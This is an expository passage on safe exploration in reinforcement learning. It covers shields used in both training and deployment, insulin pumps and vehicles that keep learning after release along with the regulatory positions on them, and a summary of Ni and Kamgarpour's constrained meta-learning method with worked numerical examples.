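*Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), another survey, describes a conflict between safety requirements and effective exploration. According to the survey, some safety violations during training are inevitable without complete knowledge of the environment. It describes prior knowledge, such as demonstrations or definitions of risk, as likely to help most, though often specific to one task.

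Developers can avoid much of this conflict by training the agent in a simulator, where it can fail often, including in rare emergencies that they would never create on purpose with a real patient or car. This supports putting safety in deployment first, because enforcing strict safety in simulated training would protect nobody and could make the released policy worse. When the agent trains on real equipment, developers have to weigh what it would learn from a failure against the damage the failure would cause.

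### One shield for both phases

Developers may not have to choose between safety in training and safety in use if the same shield can provide both. The left-turn shield of Bouton and colleagues did so in simulation, and the agent earned as much reward in training as one without a shield. The shield also made the reward easier to design, because the reward no longer had to balance speed against the risk of a crash. The stored actions that Hsu and colleagues used to make training safer also reduced failures in testing.

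Xu and colleagues note that methods which correct each unsafe action depend on precise predictions of the next state, so they suit only systems with relatively simple dynamics. A shield used in both training and deployment will therefore fail in both if its predictions are wrong in the same way. Developers may then see no violations in a simulator built on the same faulty model, and release the policy with too much confidence.

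### Learning after release

Some products keep adapting after release, so training and deployment overlap. The iLet insulin pump needs only the user's body weight to start. According to the FDA, its algorithm then learns over time how to meet that person's insulin needs. The FDA does not describe the algorithm as reinforcement learning, and adapting to a patient does not require trying out random doses. But a pump that used reinforcement learning would also have to start dosing before it had much data on the patient.

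Each new user would then start a new period of learning. Suppose 100,000 people begin on the same day, and the rate of fatal errors is ten per billion decisions for the first two weeks and one per billion afterwards. There would be about four deaths in the first two weeks, from about 400 million decisions, and about ten in the rest of the year. More than a quarter of the first year's deaths would therefore occur during the two weeks of learning, so safe exploration would be part of safety in use.

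A manufacturer could instead use the statistical test for insulin settings described earlier and keep the doses unchanged until the data justify a new setting. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier account of that test, gives the wait as three to six months, which is long for a patient whose initial settings are poor.

Carmakers usually avoid the problem by freezing the software before release. At a UN meeting on vehicle rules, an expert praised CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) for highlighting the practice of developing, testing, freezing and then deploying software. At an earlier meeting, an industry expert supported the view that a new version of AI software needs its own approval if it is relevant to the vehicle's approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). On that view,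 a car that kept changing its own driving policy could need a new approval after each change.

US rules for medical devices are more flexible. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a manufacturer's advance plan for changing an AI device should state whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether they are the same for all devices or differ between them. Pumps that adapt to each patient would update automatically, and the updates would differ between pumps. The manufacturer would have to test the learning process itself, because nobody could review every resulting policy before a patient used it.

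Regulators also need to keep monitoring systems after approving them. The first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026, requires manufacturers to make a safety case and to monitor and report on vehicles in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

When a product keeps learning, the safety requirement should apply to any decision that can hurt someone. Violations are acceptable in a simulator, but every policy tried on a patient or in traffic should meet the requirement, even if the developers still call that phase training.

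### Safe meta-learning

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, apply this distinction in a formal method. Meta-learning means learning from many related tasks in order to learn a new one faster. For insulin, each task could be a different patient. The agent may break the cost limit during simulated training, but every policy it then tries on the real task must meet the limit. The method has six steps:

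1. In simulation, sample many tasks and keep a smaller reference set that closely matches almost all of them.
2. Train a near-optimal policy for each reference task, and record its expected reward and cost.
3. Train one cautious policy that meets the limit on every reference task, with a safety margin $\xi$.
4. On the real task, begin with the cautious policy. Choose the trained policy with the highest predicted reward as a candidate, and gradually introduce it.
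5. Compare the measured reward and cost with the predictions. If they differ too much, discard the candidate and return to step 4.
6. If they agree, use the candidate more often, until it runs in almost every episode.

The agent combines the cautious policy $\pi_s$ and the candidate $\pi_l$ as

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_s + \alpha\,\pi_l$$

At the start of each episode, it picks the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise the cautious policy, then follows its choice throughout.

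The limit therefore applies to the average over episodes. Suppose it allows 10 minutes of low glucose a day, the cautious policy causes 2 minutes and the candidate policy might cause 82. The agent could use the candidate policy on one day in ten and stay within the limit, because $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 82 = 10$. The patient could still have 82 minutes of low glucose on that day.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture meets the average limit and the final policy is close to the best one. The amount of real data required grows roughly with

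$$\frac{C}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^5}$$

where $C$ is the number of reference tasks needed to cover most of the possible tasks, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed loss of reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They also prove that, in the hardest cases, no algorithm can do much better. Earlier training helps most when the tasks are similar, because $C$ is then small. Halving the safety margin requires at least four times as much data.

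The simulated phase is also demanding. If 100 reference tasks are enough, the algorithm would start by sampling about 48 million tasks to guarantee success with a probability of about 93 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 1 out of a possible 10, the reference tasks would have to match new ones to within about 0.00065 in every reward, cost and probability.

The experiment was much simpler. An agent moved through a grid of 49 squares, some of them unsafe, and the tasks differed only in how often a random move replaced the one it chose. While learning ten new tasks, Ni and Kamgarpour's method and three alternatives all met the cost limit, but Ni and Kamgarpour's method lost about half as much reward as the best alternative.

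The assumption that one cautious policy is safe for everyone may fail for insulin. Suppose three patients are at 200 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 70, 40 and 10 mg/dL respectively. A dose of 1.86 units brings the first two to about 70 and 126, both in range, but leaves the third at 181, which is too high. A larger dose would take the first patient below 70, so no single dose keeps all three in range. The proof also assumes that the real patient comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Ni and Kamgarpour leave distribution shift to future work.
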